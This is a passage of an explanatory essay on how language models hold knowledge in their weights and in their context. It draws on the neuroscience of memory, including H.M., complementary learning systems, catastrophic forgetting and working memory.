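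Fine-tuning did better in this study than reading examples in the prompt, both on cities and on other tasks, such as estimating a coin's bias from individual flips. The setup favoured fine-tuning, because the prompt held at most 200 examples while training used thousands, and the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing. But going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 made little difference, so having fewer examples may not explain the gap. Gradual changes to weights seem well suited to combining many small pieces of evidence that point the same way.

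The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that results on similar tests also varied between versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Its conjectured explanation is that the internal representations needed for these inferences can suddenly break or recover.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could chain two facts learned in training. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could usually answer if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though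 their training had included direct answers to 450 other questions of this kind.

One possible reason is the order of the layers. If a model looks up Russ's spouse in a late layer but stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier one, it finds Hay's name too late to use it. The researchers therefore trained facts about spouses into the lower layers of a Llama 3 model and facts about birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still couldn't chain them.

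Models were better at combining two facts when both were in the same training document or in the prompt. A Llama 3 model could also sometimes combine a new fact with one it already knew. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it might name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have.

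Balesni and colleagues suspect that learning to produce "Hay" as an answer doesn't prepare the model to start another lookup from Hay. This might also explain why the model succeeded with Scala, which it had already seen in many different sentences, though the researchers found that result surprising.

More recent models are much better at this with real facts. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. He was 86, so the answer is radon. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Claude Opus 4.5.

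So it would be wrong to say that models can't combine what is in their weights. How training presented a fact seems to matter a great deal. A model that has seen a fact in only one form may be unable to use it in others, while familiar facts, or facts with a lot of related evidence, are easier to combine. Reading a fact makes its original form matter less, provided that training has taught the model to use its context. (Lampinen and colleagues mention work comparing this difference in flexibility with a similar one in people.)

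### What happens when the context contradicts the weights?

The experiments with invented facts avoid conflict with what a model learned in training. To study such conflict, researchers put a statement in the prompt that contradicts a learned fact, then see which answer the model gives.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small models, with false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of Poland is London". Whether a model answered London or Warsaw depended strongly on how often its training data mentioned the country and the false capital.

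A model's response also depends on how believable the context is. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o, documents with altered drug doses, sports records and other details. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They were less likely to do so when the altered value was far from the truth, and more likely when they had been less confident in their original answer.

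Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models readily based their answers on a coherent, convincing text in the prompt, even when it contradicted their stored knowledge. When the prompt also contained evidence supporting their stored knowledge, their answers tended to follow that evidence instead.

None of this necessarily shows a lack of control. If a document lists a dose a hundred times too high, a good model should give it little weight, as a pharmacist would. To test control fairly, researchers therefore have to tell the model which source to use.

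Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) ran a test like this in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They might tell a model that Paris is in England, ask it where Paris is, and instruct it either to follow the text or to ignore it. The correct answer was "England" in the first case and "France" in the second. After fine-tuning on the task, models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families were right 85% to 95% of the time.

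### Is there a switch between the two?

Yu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that affect which answer it gives when the context contradicts what it learned in training. They found that some attention heads made the answer in the context more likely, while others did the same for the answer from training. Changing the strength of a single head's output could make a model give the answer from the context 88% of the time.

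Minder and colleagues found something closer to a switch. In each model, one direction in the activations of a single layer indicated whether the model would follow the context or its stored knowledge. Setting the activations to a chosen value along that direction can be written as

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u

Here h is the activation vector and u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction. The product u·h measures how far h extends in that direction. The formula replaces this amount with a chosen number, c, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. One value of c pushes the model towards "England", and another towards "France".

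The researchers found this direction in fine-tuned models, but it also worked in versions of the same models without that fine-tuning. So the mechanism was probably already there, and the fine-tuning taught the models to use it when instructed.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that influential attention heads could contribute both to the answer a model learned in training and to the one it reads in the prompt. Reading and remembering therefore don't necessarily use separate parts of the model, which makes it harder to control the model by turning some heads up and others down. A single direction could still determine the outcome if it influences how later layers choose between the two answers.

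Models therefore have some independent control over whether they use what they learned in training or what they are reading now, and training can make that control fairly reliable. Without such training, strong habits learned earlier can override even a clear instruction. For example, models asked to number Python lists from 1 kept counting from 0.

Storing new information in the weights can also interfere with reading from the prompt. When Niu and colleagues updated the weights on a set of facts and also put those facts in the prompt, the models often recalled them less accurately than from the prompt alone. Accuracy fell from 100% to 53% in the largest Qwen model after 2 update steps, and to 19% in the Llama model after 20. The updates had changed the weights that the models used to read the prompt. Reading can't alter stored information in the same way, because it doesn't change the weights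 of an ordinary model.

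## How do the hippocampus and neocortex divide learning, and does a language model do the same?

Brains also have to add new information without damaging existing knowledge. The best-known theory of how mammals do this holds that the hippocampus learns quickly and gradually trains the neocortex, which learns slowly. Much of the evidence goes back to one patient, known as H.M.

### What did H.M. lose?

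Henry Molaison had epilepsy that drugs couldn't control. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison's seizures eased, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds.

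After the operation, the patient couldn't recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. He had also forgotten some earlier events, such as the death of a favourite uncle three years before. But his personality and general knowledge seemed unaffected, and he remembered the more distant past. Tests found no problem with his reasoning or perception, according to *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function*. In later studies, patients with similar damage could recall three-letter words as well as comparable healthy people after delays of up to 12 seconds.

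H.M. could still learn new motor skills, and by walking from room to room every day he came to know the layout of his house. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) lists similar findings from other patients. With practice, they get better at tracing a shape they can see only in a mirror. After studying examples that follow a hidden set of rules, they can judge as well as anyone else whether a new example follows those rules. But they have great difficulty learning arbitrary pairs of words.

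### Why did his older memories survive?

Damage to the hippocampus mostly affects memories formed shortly before the damage, while very old memories seem intact. In some severe cases, the loss extends back 15 years or more.

Perhaps the brain stores every memory in both the hippocampus and the neocortex from the start, and the copy in the hippocampus fades faster. Older memories would then depend less on the hippocampus, even though nothing had passed from one store to the other. But under this explanation, an animal without a hippocampus should never have better memories of older events than of newer ones, because its only copy, in the neocortex, also fades.

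Experiments with animals found that they can be. Kim and Fanselow (1992) gave rats electric shocks in a chamber, each paired with a tone. A rat that remembers the chamber freezes when it returns there. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of the shocks showed no sign of remembering the place, but those that lost it weeks later remembered it much better. The memory must have grown stronger somewhere else in the meantime. (All the rats still feared the tone itself, so that simpler association didn't depend on the hippocampus.)

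Monkeys showed a similar pattern. Removing the hippocampal system badly impaired their memory of what they had learned two or four weeks before surgery, but not of what they had learned earlier.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The brain stores a memory in one place and then spends years building it up in another, which seems wasteful. McClelland and colleagues proposed a possible reason for this, based on a weakness of artificial neural networks.

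In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested a small network on a memory task that psychologists had given to people 30 years earlier. The learner memorises a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel and table–street, then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as locomotive–banana and table–basket. When people had stopped improving on the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right, even though its input indicated which list was being tested.

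McCloskey and Cohen saw the same thing with arithmetic. They trained a network on sums that involved adding 1, then on sums that involved adding 2. After one round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones properly. At first it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

The same problem, on a smaller scale, changed Cleo's address when Ada moved house. Training on the second list adjusts the weights to fit that list, and nothing in the training keeps them suitable for the first. The network learned both lists without trouble when the researchers mixed them from the start.

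Networks generalise because similar things have similar patterns of activity. Giving each item a pattern that doesn't overlap with any other would avoid the interference, but it would also prevent this generalisation. If a network's patterns for "robin" and "sparrow" had nothing in common, training it on robins would teach it nothing about sparrows.

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues showed both sides of this trade-off in a small network designed by David Rumelhart. The network learned facts about eight living things: oak, pine, rose, daisy, robin, canary, salmon and sunfish. Each input paired a living thing with a relation, such as "robin can", and the correct output was every valid completion, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". The network went through the full set of facts 500 times, adjusting its weights slightly after each one.

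The input didn't indicate that robins resemble canaries. After 25 rounds, the network's internal patterns were still arranged more or less at random, with oak closer to canary than to pine. By round 200 it had separated plants from animals, and by round 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Children similarly learn broad distinctions between kinds of things before finer ones.

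These overlapping patterns helped the network infer facts about new animals. The researchers taught it only what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixing this in with the old facts, and it gave sparrows a pattern close to those of robins and canaries. It then answered correctly that a sparrow can fly, although nobody had trained it on that.

McClelland and colleagues then taught the network about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. In one version, they trained it on only the new fact, over and over. It learned quickly, but it started to treat the other animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as things that swim and don't fly. The damage was worst for the other birds. In the other version, they mixed the penguin with all the old facts, which they call interleaved learning. The network took much longer to learn, but its other knowledge hardly suffered.

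### Why use small steps?

Mixing old and new examples works only if each one changes the weights slightly. Suppose a learner keeps a single number, w, as its estimate of the share of birds that can fly, and updates it after each bird:

w ← w + ε(x − w)

Here x is 1 if the bird flies and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the learning rate. If w is 0.9 and the learner meets a penguin, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 0.45, while a rate of 0.01 lowers it to 0.891. After many randomly chosen birds, the estimate is about as reliable as an average over 3 birds at the higher rate and 199 at the lower one.

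Learning slowly also helps in networks with several layers. The effect of changing one weight depends on the others, so large changes to many weights at once can undermine each other.

But an animal may encounter something important only once, and it can't wait for its other experiences to be repeated. McClelland and colleagues therefore argue that a brain needs a second system, which can store a single experience immediately and keep it until the slower system has had enough repetition to learn it. Their theory, called complementary learning systems, builds on an idea that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1971.

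In their account, an experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and the hippocampus stores a compressed version of it by changing the connections between its neurons. Few hippocampal neurons fire at any one time, so even similar experiences produce patterns with little overlap. This limits interference between memories but makes the hippocampus worse at finding what many experiences have in common. Part of an experience can later reactivate the stored pattern, which reinstates the rest in the neocortex. Each time this happens, whether during remembering, rest or sleep, the connections in the neocortex change a little. H.M.'s oldest memories would have survived because by 1953 they no longer depended on the hippocampus.

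This process could also turn events into general knowledge. In the paper's example, someone watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon during a family reunion. If the person later thinks about the landing in many settings, the neocortex keeps what those occasions share, such as Armstrong's words. It may never store the reunion, because the hippocampal trace could fade before the reunion has come up often enough.

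McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain divides learning between a fast learner, the hippocampus, and a slow one, the neocortex. Both store information in connections between neurons. The researchers assume that the neocortex's knowledge is "embedded in the very neural circuits that carry out the tasks" that use it. The neocortex would therefore mix knowledge with thinking, as language models do, although people who criticize the models for this sometimes hold up the brain as a better design.

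### What is the evidence for replay?

The theory requires the hippocampus to reactivate recent experiences after they end. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded between 50 and 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats. Neurons that tended to fire together while a rat explored a space also fired together when it later rested or slept somewhere else. They had not done so during sleep before the exploration.

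The 1995 paper acknowledged that there was little direct evidence for the next step, in which the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex. Evidence has grown since. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) cites studies in which activity from the original experience returns to the cortex during recall, depends on the hippocampus, and is necessary for remembering. These studies concern deliberate recall, so they don't show that replay during sleep trains the neocortex.

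There is also some evidence that real brains suffer when practice isn't varied. McClelland and colleagues report Michael Merzenich's finding that highly repetitive movements made neurons in the sensory cortex respond less distinctly. Monkeys and people with this problem lost coordination in the affected limb. They recovered with physical therapy that mixed many different exercises, as the theory would suggest.

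### Can the neocortex learn quickly?

Tse and colleagues (2007) found that the neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. They taught rats to link each of six flavours to a place in an arena where food was buried. At the start of each trial, the rats tasted one flavour and then had to find more of it. The rats improved gradually over 16 sessions.

The researchers then replaced two of the flavours and their locations with new ones, which the rats learned in one session. Two days later, the researchers surgically destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats still remembered both the old and new locations, but they couldn't learn any more pairs. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned nothing measurable about two new flavours from a single session.

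The neocortex had therefore taken in new information within 48 hours, rather than over weeks or years. But the rats needed the hippocampus to learn the original layout, and probably needed it for part of those 48 hours.

McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to Rumelhart's network and noted that the penguin had been an unusually difficult example because it contradicted what the network had learned about birds. He tried a trout, which swims like other fish, and a cardinal, which flies like other birds. At the same learning rate, the network learned each in far fewer presentations than the penguin, with little interference.

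This preserves the theory but revises it, because the neocortex's learning speed is no longer fixed and depends on how well new material fits what it already knows. A 2016 review by Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland added this revision to the theory. It also gave the hippocampus a larger role, arguing that the hippocampus can support some generalisation across episodes and that replay can favour the experiences that matter most to an animal's goals. Kumaran told R&D World that the theory had inspired the replay buffer in DeepMind's game-playing networks, which stored recent play and mixed it into later training.

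### Do vivid memories ever leave the hippocampus?

In the 1995 theory, facts and personal episodes consolidate in the same way. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed a different account in 1997, called multiple trace theory. In their account, general knowledge can become independent of the hippocampus, but remembering an event in vivid detail always requires it, however old the event is.

The case of K.C., described in *Memory as Social Glue*, supports this view. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus on both sides. He could no longer re-experience personal events from any period of his life, but he kept his language, his working memory, and most of the general knowledge he had acquired before the accident. His injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, so his case may not show what the hippocampus does by itself.

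Animal studies conflict too. In *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity*, researchers trained rats to fear a chamber, then destroyed the hippocampus either one week or five weeks later. Both groups forgot equally, unlike the rats in Kim and Fanselow's study. Such surgery can cause seizures that might damage other parts of the brain, but suppressing the seizures did not change the result.

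A memory may outlast the hippocampus but lose its detail, which would reconcile these findings. Gershman and colleagues describe an experiment by Gordon Winocur and colleagues in which rats received a shock in one chamber. A day later the rats froze only in that chamber, but after a week they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original chamber made the memory specific again, but not in rats without a hippocampus. So whether an old memory seems to have moved out of the hippocampus may depend on whether the test measures its gist or its details.

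### Could neurons protect old memories themselves?

The argument for two systems assumes that learning something new in a shared network disturbs what the network has already learned. In *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, August 2026), Onasch, Miehl and colleagues modelled a way for neurons to avoid much of that disturbance.

A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. In the model, each excitatory neuron has several branches, and inhibitory signals that vary with the context determine which branches can change. The same neuron can therefore belong to different groups of strongly connected cells through different branches. Learning in one context does not change the branches used in other contexts.

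*How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) reports that the simulated groups overlapped without erasing each other and could be recalled from partial input. They also learned to use sound to tell apart images that looked the same. This summary comes from SyNergy, a Munich research cluster to which one of the researchers belongs.

The mechanism still needs experimental confirmation, as The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) points out. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* cites some related evidence from living animals, a 2015 experiment by Cichon and Gan in which learning different movements strengthened connections on different dendrites.

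If the neocortex works like this, it may need less interleaving than the 1995 theory implied. But the model depends on a context signal to select the right branch, and protecting old connections alone doesn't explain why the animals without a hippocampus remembered older events better than recent ones. The model seems more likely to supplement the two-system theory than to replace it.

The hippocampus may also keep memories apart when they share cells. A 2026 mouse study by Zhe Chen, György Buzsáki and colleagues, reported by Neuroscience News, found that certain hub neurons in the hippocampus take part in many memories without mixing them up. These neurons also replay waking activity during sleep.

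### Are weights like the neocortex, and context like the hippocampus?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's weights to the neocortex, in-context learning to the hippocampus together with the brain's temporary workspace, and fine-tuning to consolidation. The comparison is part of a theory of social norms, and the paper offers no proof or experimental test of it. It cites studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas. Those studies suggest that parts of the neocortex may predict words somewhat as a model does, but they don't show that a context window works like a hippocampus.

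The comparison between weights and neocortex is the better one. Pretraining is a form of interleaved learning because it mixes documents on every subject and changes the weights in many small steps. It produces overlapping patterns that generalise, and rapid changes damage them. Niu and colleagues found near-zero recall after a few weight updates, which also fits the theory.

According to McClelland and colleagues, people with severe amnesia can slowly learn material that they encounter repeatedly, but often they can use it only in the setting where they learned it. This resembles the reversal curse, where fine-tuned models could use a fact in only one direction. Both findings fit the idea that gradual learning strengthens the particular association that the learner practised, though neither explains the other.

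Fine-tuning is a poor match for consolidation unless developers mix the new material with old. Training on new documents alone is closer to training the network only on facts about penguins, which disrupted what it had already learned about other animals.

A more basic difference between a model's context and the hippocampus is how long they keep information. The hippocampus stores an experience by changing connections and can bring it back days or years later, while a context normally disappears when the conversation ends. In this respect the context is closer to what H.M. could keep in mind for 30 seconds without an intact hippocampus. Yet a model can also learn hundreds of arbitrary pairs from one reading of its context, which people with his kind of amnesia can't do. The context seems to be short-lived like working memory but able to learn from a single example like the hippocampus.

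Leibo and colleagues' formal model has a memory bank outside the network that resembles the hippocampus more closely. It saves each experience and later returns relevant ones to the context. An ordinary language model has no such bank, but Lampinen and colleagues in effect added one in their experiments on latent learning by retrieving old training documents.

### Is attention a form of hippocampal retrieval?

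James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens (2022) made a more exact comparison between a transformer and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus that predicts what an animal will sense as it moves around. The model combines what the animal senses with a code for its location, stores the combination, and uses similar combinations to retrieve it later.

Gershman and colleagues explain that this retrieval, like attention, is a form of key-value memory. This is a mathematical result, but the model is also linked to data because its units behave like real neurons. In a simulated open space, some units respond to one location, like place cells in the hippocampus. Others respond at points that form a hexagonal grid, like grid cells in the neighboring entorhinal cortex.

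The resemblance depends on changes to the transformer. Standard transformers use fixed codes for a token's position in the text. Whittington and colleagues got realistic cells only with position codes that the model learns and updates with each movement. Their model also uses the stored combinations as both keys and values, whereas a language model computes the two separately.

Even if attention were exactly equivalent to a model of the hippocampus, the hippocampus itself might work differently, and other models also fit some of the evidence. One of them, Vector-HaSH, gives memories fixed addresses, or keys, instead of learned ones. Its recall declines gradually as memories accumulate, much as people's does, while many other models fail suddenly past a certain number of memories. So it isn't settled whether the brain learns its keys, as a transformer does.

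Li Ji-An and colleagues (2024) compared attention with human behaviour rather than with brain cells. They studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". Similarly, people who recall a list of words in any order tend to follow each word with one of its neighbours from the list, most often the one that came next.

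A psychological theory called the contextual maintenance and retrieval model attributes this habit to a mental context that drifts slowly as the list goes on. Recalling a word also brings back its context, which then cues the words around it. Ji-An and colleagues showed that induction heads can be described in similar terms, and that the attention patterns of some heads in trained language models resemble the human pattern. Switching those heads off made the models worse at in-context learning. But this doesn't show that the brain uses attention. Expecting familiar sequences to repeat helps any reader of text, so models and people could have developed the same habit in different ways. And as in the digit-span test, the model still has the list in its context window, whereas people don't.

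### Keys in one place, values in another

Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain has a key-value memory divided between two regions. The hippocampus and nearby areas hold the keys, and the neocortex holds the values. They compare this to a book, whose index helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it. (An older theory of the hippocampus as an index makes much the same claim.)

Attention and several classic models of memory are mathematically versions of one formula. They differ in how they measure the similarity between a query and a key, and in how strongly they favour the best match over the others. A small simulation by Gershman and colleagues illustrates why separate keys and values may help. During training, the keys for different classes moved apart, making them easier to distinguish, while the values came to match the content the network had to return. Neither the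 mathematics nor the simulation shows where keys or values would be found in a brain.

The evidence for that comes from experiments of several kinds:

- In birds that hide food, groups of hippocampal cells had a distinct pattern for each of more than 100 hiding places, even when two hiding places were at the same spot. The patterns returned when the bird retrieved the food.
- When people learned overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for the shared stretches became less alike, as one would expect of keys that have to distinguish the routes.
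- People can often tell whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give the answer. They may be finding a matching key before they retrieve the value.

Gershman and colleagues also argue that forgetting is mainly a failure to find memories that are still there. In one study, people learned the locations of a set of words on a display. Over time they forgot more of the locations entirely, but remembered the rest as precisely as before.

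To show how this could work in a network, Gershman and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then to tell T-shirts from trousers. After the clothing training, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. Irie and colleagues had shown that one can write trained weights as a list of past inputs and error signals. When Gershman and colleagues strengthened the entries from the digit training, the network could classify digits again without retraining. Similarly, researchers have restored lost memories in animals by using light to reactivate particular cells.

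But strengthening those entries required a record of which changes had come from the digits, and the finished weights don't contain that record. The simulation assumes that the brain keeps memories separate enough to do this, which is the point in dispute.

H.M. is also a problem for the simplest version of this proposal. If the hippocampus holds the keys to all episodes, removing it should make old ones as hard to retrieve as recent ones. That describes K.C. better than H.M., whose early memories seemed normal. The proposal could still account for H.M. if the neocortex eventually becomes able to retrieve its own contents without the hippocampus, but that would reintroduce something like consolidation.

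A transformer doesn't store keys and values in different places either, since its cache and its feed-forward layers each hold both. It resembles the brain in having distinct keys and values, but not in where it keeps them. Gershman and colleagues call the connections "speculative" and say that how the brain could implement such a memory remains an open question.

### Does a deployed model have amnesia?

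Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues' comparison of a deployed model to an amnesic patient is right on its main point, since neither H.M. nor the model keeps a lasting record of new facts and events. In other respects they differ:

| | H.M. | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier general knowledge | Largely intact | Intact |
| Earlier personal memories | Older ones intact, recent ones impaired | None |
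| New information, for now | About 30 seconds | As long as it stays in the context |
| New arbitrary associations | Severely impaired | Learned at once, lost with the context |
| New skills from practice | Could be lasting | Lost with the context |

Within a conversation, the model can retain much more new information than H.M. could. It can read a long report and then answer questions about the first page, whereas he would have forgotten the beginning long before he reached the end.

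Once a conversation is over, a deployed language model is less able to learn from it than H.M. would have been. He lost most of his hippocampus, which learns quickly, but his neocortex could still learn slowly, which is why he could get to know his house. A deployed model's weights don't change at all. If we compare the weights to the neocortex, the model has no hippocampus and a neocortex that has stopped learning, so repeating something across separate conversations won't teach it anything.

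K.C. is a closer match in one way, because he kept his general knowledge and his working memory but could not re-experience any event from his past. But he had lived through those events and once remembered them. A language model may have been trained on millions of accounts of other people's experiences, but it did not live through any events during training, such as a first day at school, that it could later forget.

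The comparison can also lead to the wrong remedy. Saving conversations and retrieving them later would give a model some of the memory for new events that H.M. lacked, but its weights would remain frozen. Updating the weights after each conversation would restore slow learning, but unless old examples were mixed in, the model could lose earlier knowledge, like the network that got other birds wrong after learning about penguins.

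## Is working memory in the brain separate from stored knowledge?

H.M. could still keep information in mind briefly after losing much of his hippocampus, so working memory seems to depend on other parts of the brain. Another possible explanation is that lasting memory is more fragile, so almost any damage would affect it first. But in about 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., who had the opposite problem, which is evidence against that explanation.

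### K.F. and the case for separate stores

K.F. was very poor at repeating words he had just heard, although he still knew what words meant. According to *Verbal Working Memory as Emergent from Language Comprehension and Production*, he also did badly on tests where he only had to recognise the words, so his problem wasn't just with speaking. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* reports that Shallice and Warrington's patients with this problem had damage to the left side of the brain and could repeat only about two digits, not the usual seven. Their language seemed normal, and they could still form lasting memories.

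This was hard to explain under the standard theory of the time, which held that information reached long-term memory through a short-term store. If K.F.'s short-term store barely worked, he should have had trouble learning anything. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (Norris, 2017) offers a partial answer. Patients like K.F. generally learn new links between familiar words without much difficulty, but they struggle to learn new words. To learn a new word, a person has to hold its sounds in the right order until long-term memory has recorded them, whereas a familiar word is already stored there.

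In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory has several parts. One stores speech sounds for a few seconds, or longer if the person silently repeats the words. Another stores images and locations, and a "central executive" directs attention. On this account, K.F. had lost most of the speech store but little else.

Baddeley and Hitch tested the idea by having people remember letters or digits while they did a reasoning or comprehension task. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* reports that holding three items affected neither task, and that people still recalled the items. If the reasoning had needed the same store as the letters, either the reasoning or the recall should have suffered.

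When remembering words, people also tend to confuse those that sound alike after a few seconds and those with similar meanings after longer delays. Norris treats this as important evidence for a separate store based on speech.

### Is working memory just active knowledge?

Nelson Cowan and Klaus Oberauer instead see working memory as the part of long-term memory that is currently active. In this view, hearing "dog" activates what a person already knows about the word, and that knowledge doesn't need to be copied into a separate store. *Multiple neural states of representation in short-term memory?* explains how their theories differ. In Cowan's, a focus of attention holds about four items, while other recently activated items remain available but fade or suffer interference. In Oberauer's, a person has direct access to a small set of items, and a narrower focus selects among them.

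Others reject the distinction between short-term and long-term memory more completely. Robert Crowder began arguing against a separate short-term store in the late 1980s, and in 1990 James Nairne published a model in which cues retrieve memories in the same way after any delay. In his model, forgetting happens when several memories share the same cues. For example, a fruit is harder to recall from a list of fruits than from a list in which every other item is an electronic device.

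These theories explain why short-term recall depends so much on what people already know. People remember real words better than nonsense words, common words better than rare ones, and sentences better than random lists. P.V., another patient with a poor short-term memory, could repeat only one word when the words were unrelated, but up to five when they formed a sentence.

Norris replies that two stores can work together and still be separate. Knowledge might help someone reconstruct a fading memory during recall, much as a reader can fill in a smudged letter in a familiar word. Two stores could also follow the same principles, so explaining both kinds of forgetting with one principle doesn't show that there is only one store.

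His main argument is that activation can't hold the necessary information. Activating 1 and 3 isn't enough to remember the digits 1, 3, 1, because it doesn't record that 1 came twice or where the 3 came. People can also repeat a nonsense word they have never heard before, such as "blontestaping", which can't already be in their long-term memory.

Cowan responded in 2019 by adding pointers to the activated items and a way of linking items to their roles. Norris (2019) replied in *Even an Activated Long-Term Memory System Still Needs a Separate Short-Term Store* that this was "an exercise in relabeling", since a system with those additions would contain a short-term store under another name. That seems fair for the order of the items, but the two sides may still disagree about whether the temporary part holds full copies of the items or only their order, with long-term memory supplying the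 rest.

A transformer's cache has something in common with both views. For the sequence 1, 3, 1, it would hold three entries, one for each position, so it doesn't have the problem Norris describes. But each entry depends heavily on what the model learned about digits in training.

### More patients like K.F.

Critics have objected that patients like K.F. are too rare to support general conclusions, or that they have subtle language problems that researchers missed. To answer them, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025), in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, tested nine such patients, the largest group so far. They also tested a woman known as HS, who had the reverse pattern:

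| Test | Healthy people | Nine patients | HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures named, out of 20 | 19–20 | 18–20 | 10 |
| Words matched to pictures, out of 20 | 19–20 | 19–20 | 14 |
| Lists of digits repeated, out of 60 | 55 on average | 17–35 | 39 |
| Lists of words repeated, out of 40 | 37 on average | 6–25 | 20 |

The nine patients had little or no trouble with single words but did badly with lists. HS had great difficulty understanding and naming things, yet she repeated more lists of digits than any of the nine. The contrast is imperfect because HS's memory for lists was also below normal, and two of the nine repeated more lists of words than she did.

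Steve Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer weren't persuaded. *Both dissociations need to be considered* (Bormann, 2026) summarises their objections and answers them. One objection is that their theories include a separate mechanism for order or attention, which the nine patients might have lost. Bormann replies that a general problem like this should also affect memory for things other than words. In the original study, seven of the patients were also tested on tapping blocks in the same order as the examiner, and all seven did better on this than with digits. The reply is only partly convincing, because two of the seven still scored at the second percentile on the blocks.

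Majerus and colleagues also point to a computer model of language in which faster decay of activation produces errors in repeating words. Bormann objects that faster decay also makes such models worse at naming pictures, which his patients did almost normally. He adds that nobody has shown the model can reproduce HS's pattern.

HS could repeat single words perfectly. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, takes this as a sign that she could still access her knowledge of how words sound and how to say them. So her case suggests that repeating a list doesn't require much access to meaning, but not that it's independent of all stored knowledge of language. Logie also wonders whether the dispute is partly about labels, because researchers can describe the same impairment as a problem with memory or with language.

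### Does the brain keep firing while it remembers?

Studies of patients can show that a person can lose one ability and keep another, but not what neurons do while someone holds a phone number in mind. Since the 1970s, researchers have recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that keep firing while a monkey waits to respond. For example, when the monkey has to remember where a light appeared, some neurons fire most for one location and keep firing after the light has gone.

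This suggests a division much like the one in a language model, with knowledge in the connections between neurons (synapses) and working memory in the neurons' activity. But researchers usually averaged such recordings over many trials, which can hide gaps in the activity.

*Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* (Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues, 2024) looked for gaps in single trials. A monkey briefly saw a spot at one of eight positions and had to look towards that position about a second and a half later. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once and trained a classifier to identify from their firing, moment by moment, which position the monkey was remembering.

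Averaged over trials, the classifier's accuracy was above chance throughout the delay. In single trials, however, the information was present for about 190 milliseconds at a time and absent for about 150. During the "off" periods, the neurons fired no more than they did at rest, and the remembered position explained only 0.7% of the variation in their firing, compared with 8.2% during the "on" periods.

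The monkeys still usually responded correctly, so their brains must have kept the information. The researchers looked for pairs of neurons in which one tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other, a sign that they may be connected. Different pairs did this for different remembered positions, even during the off periods. This fits the idea that the memory temporarily changes the strength of some synapses, though the researchers inferred the connections from spike timing and didn't measure the synapses directly.

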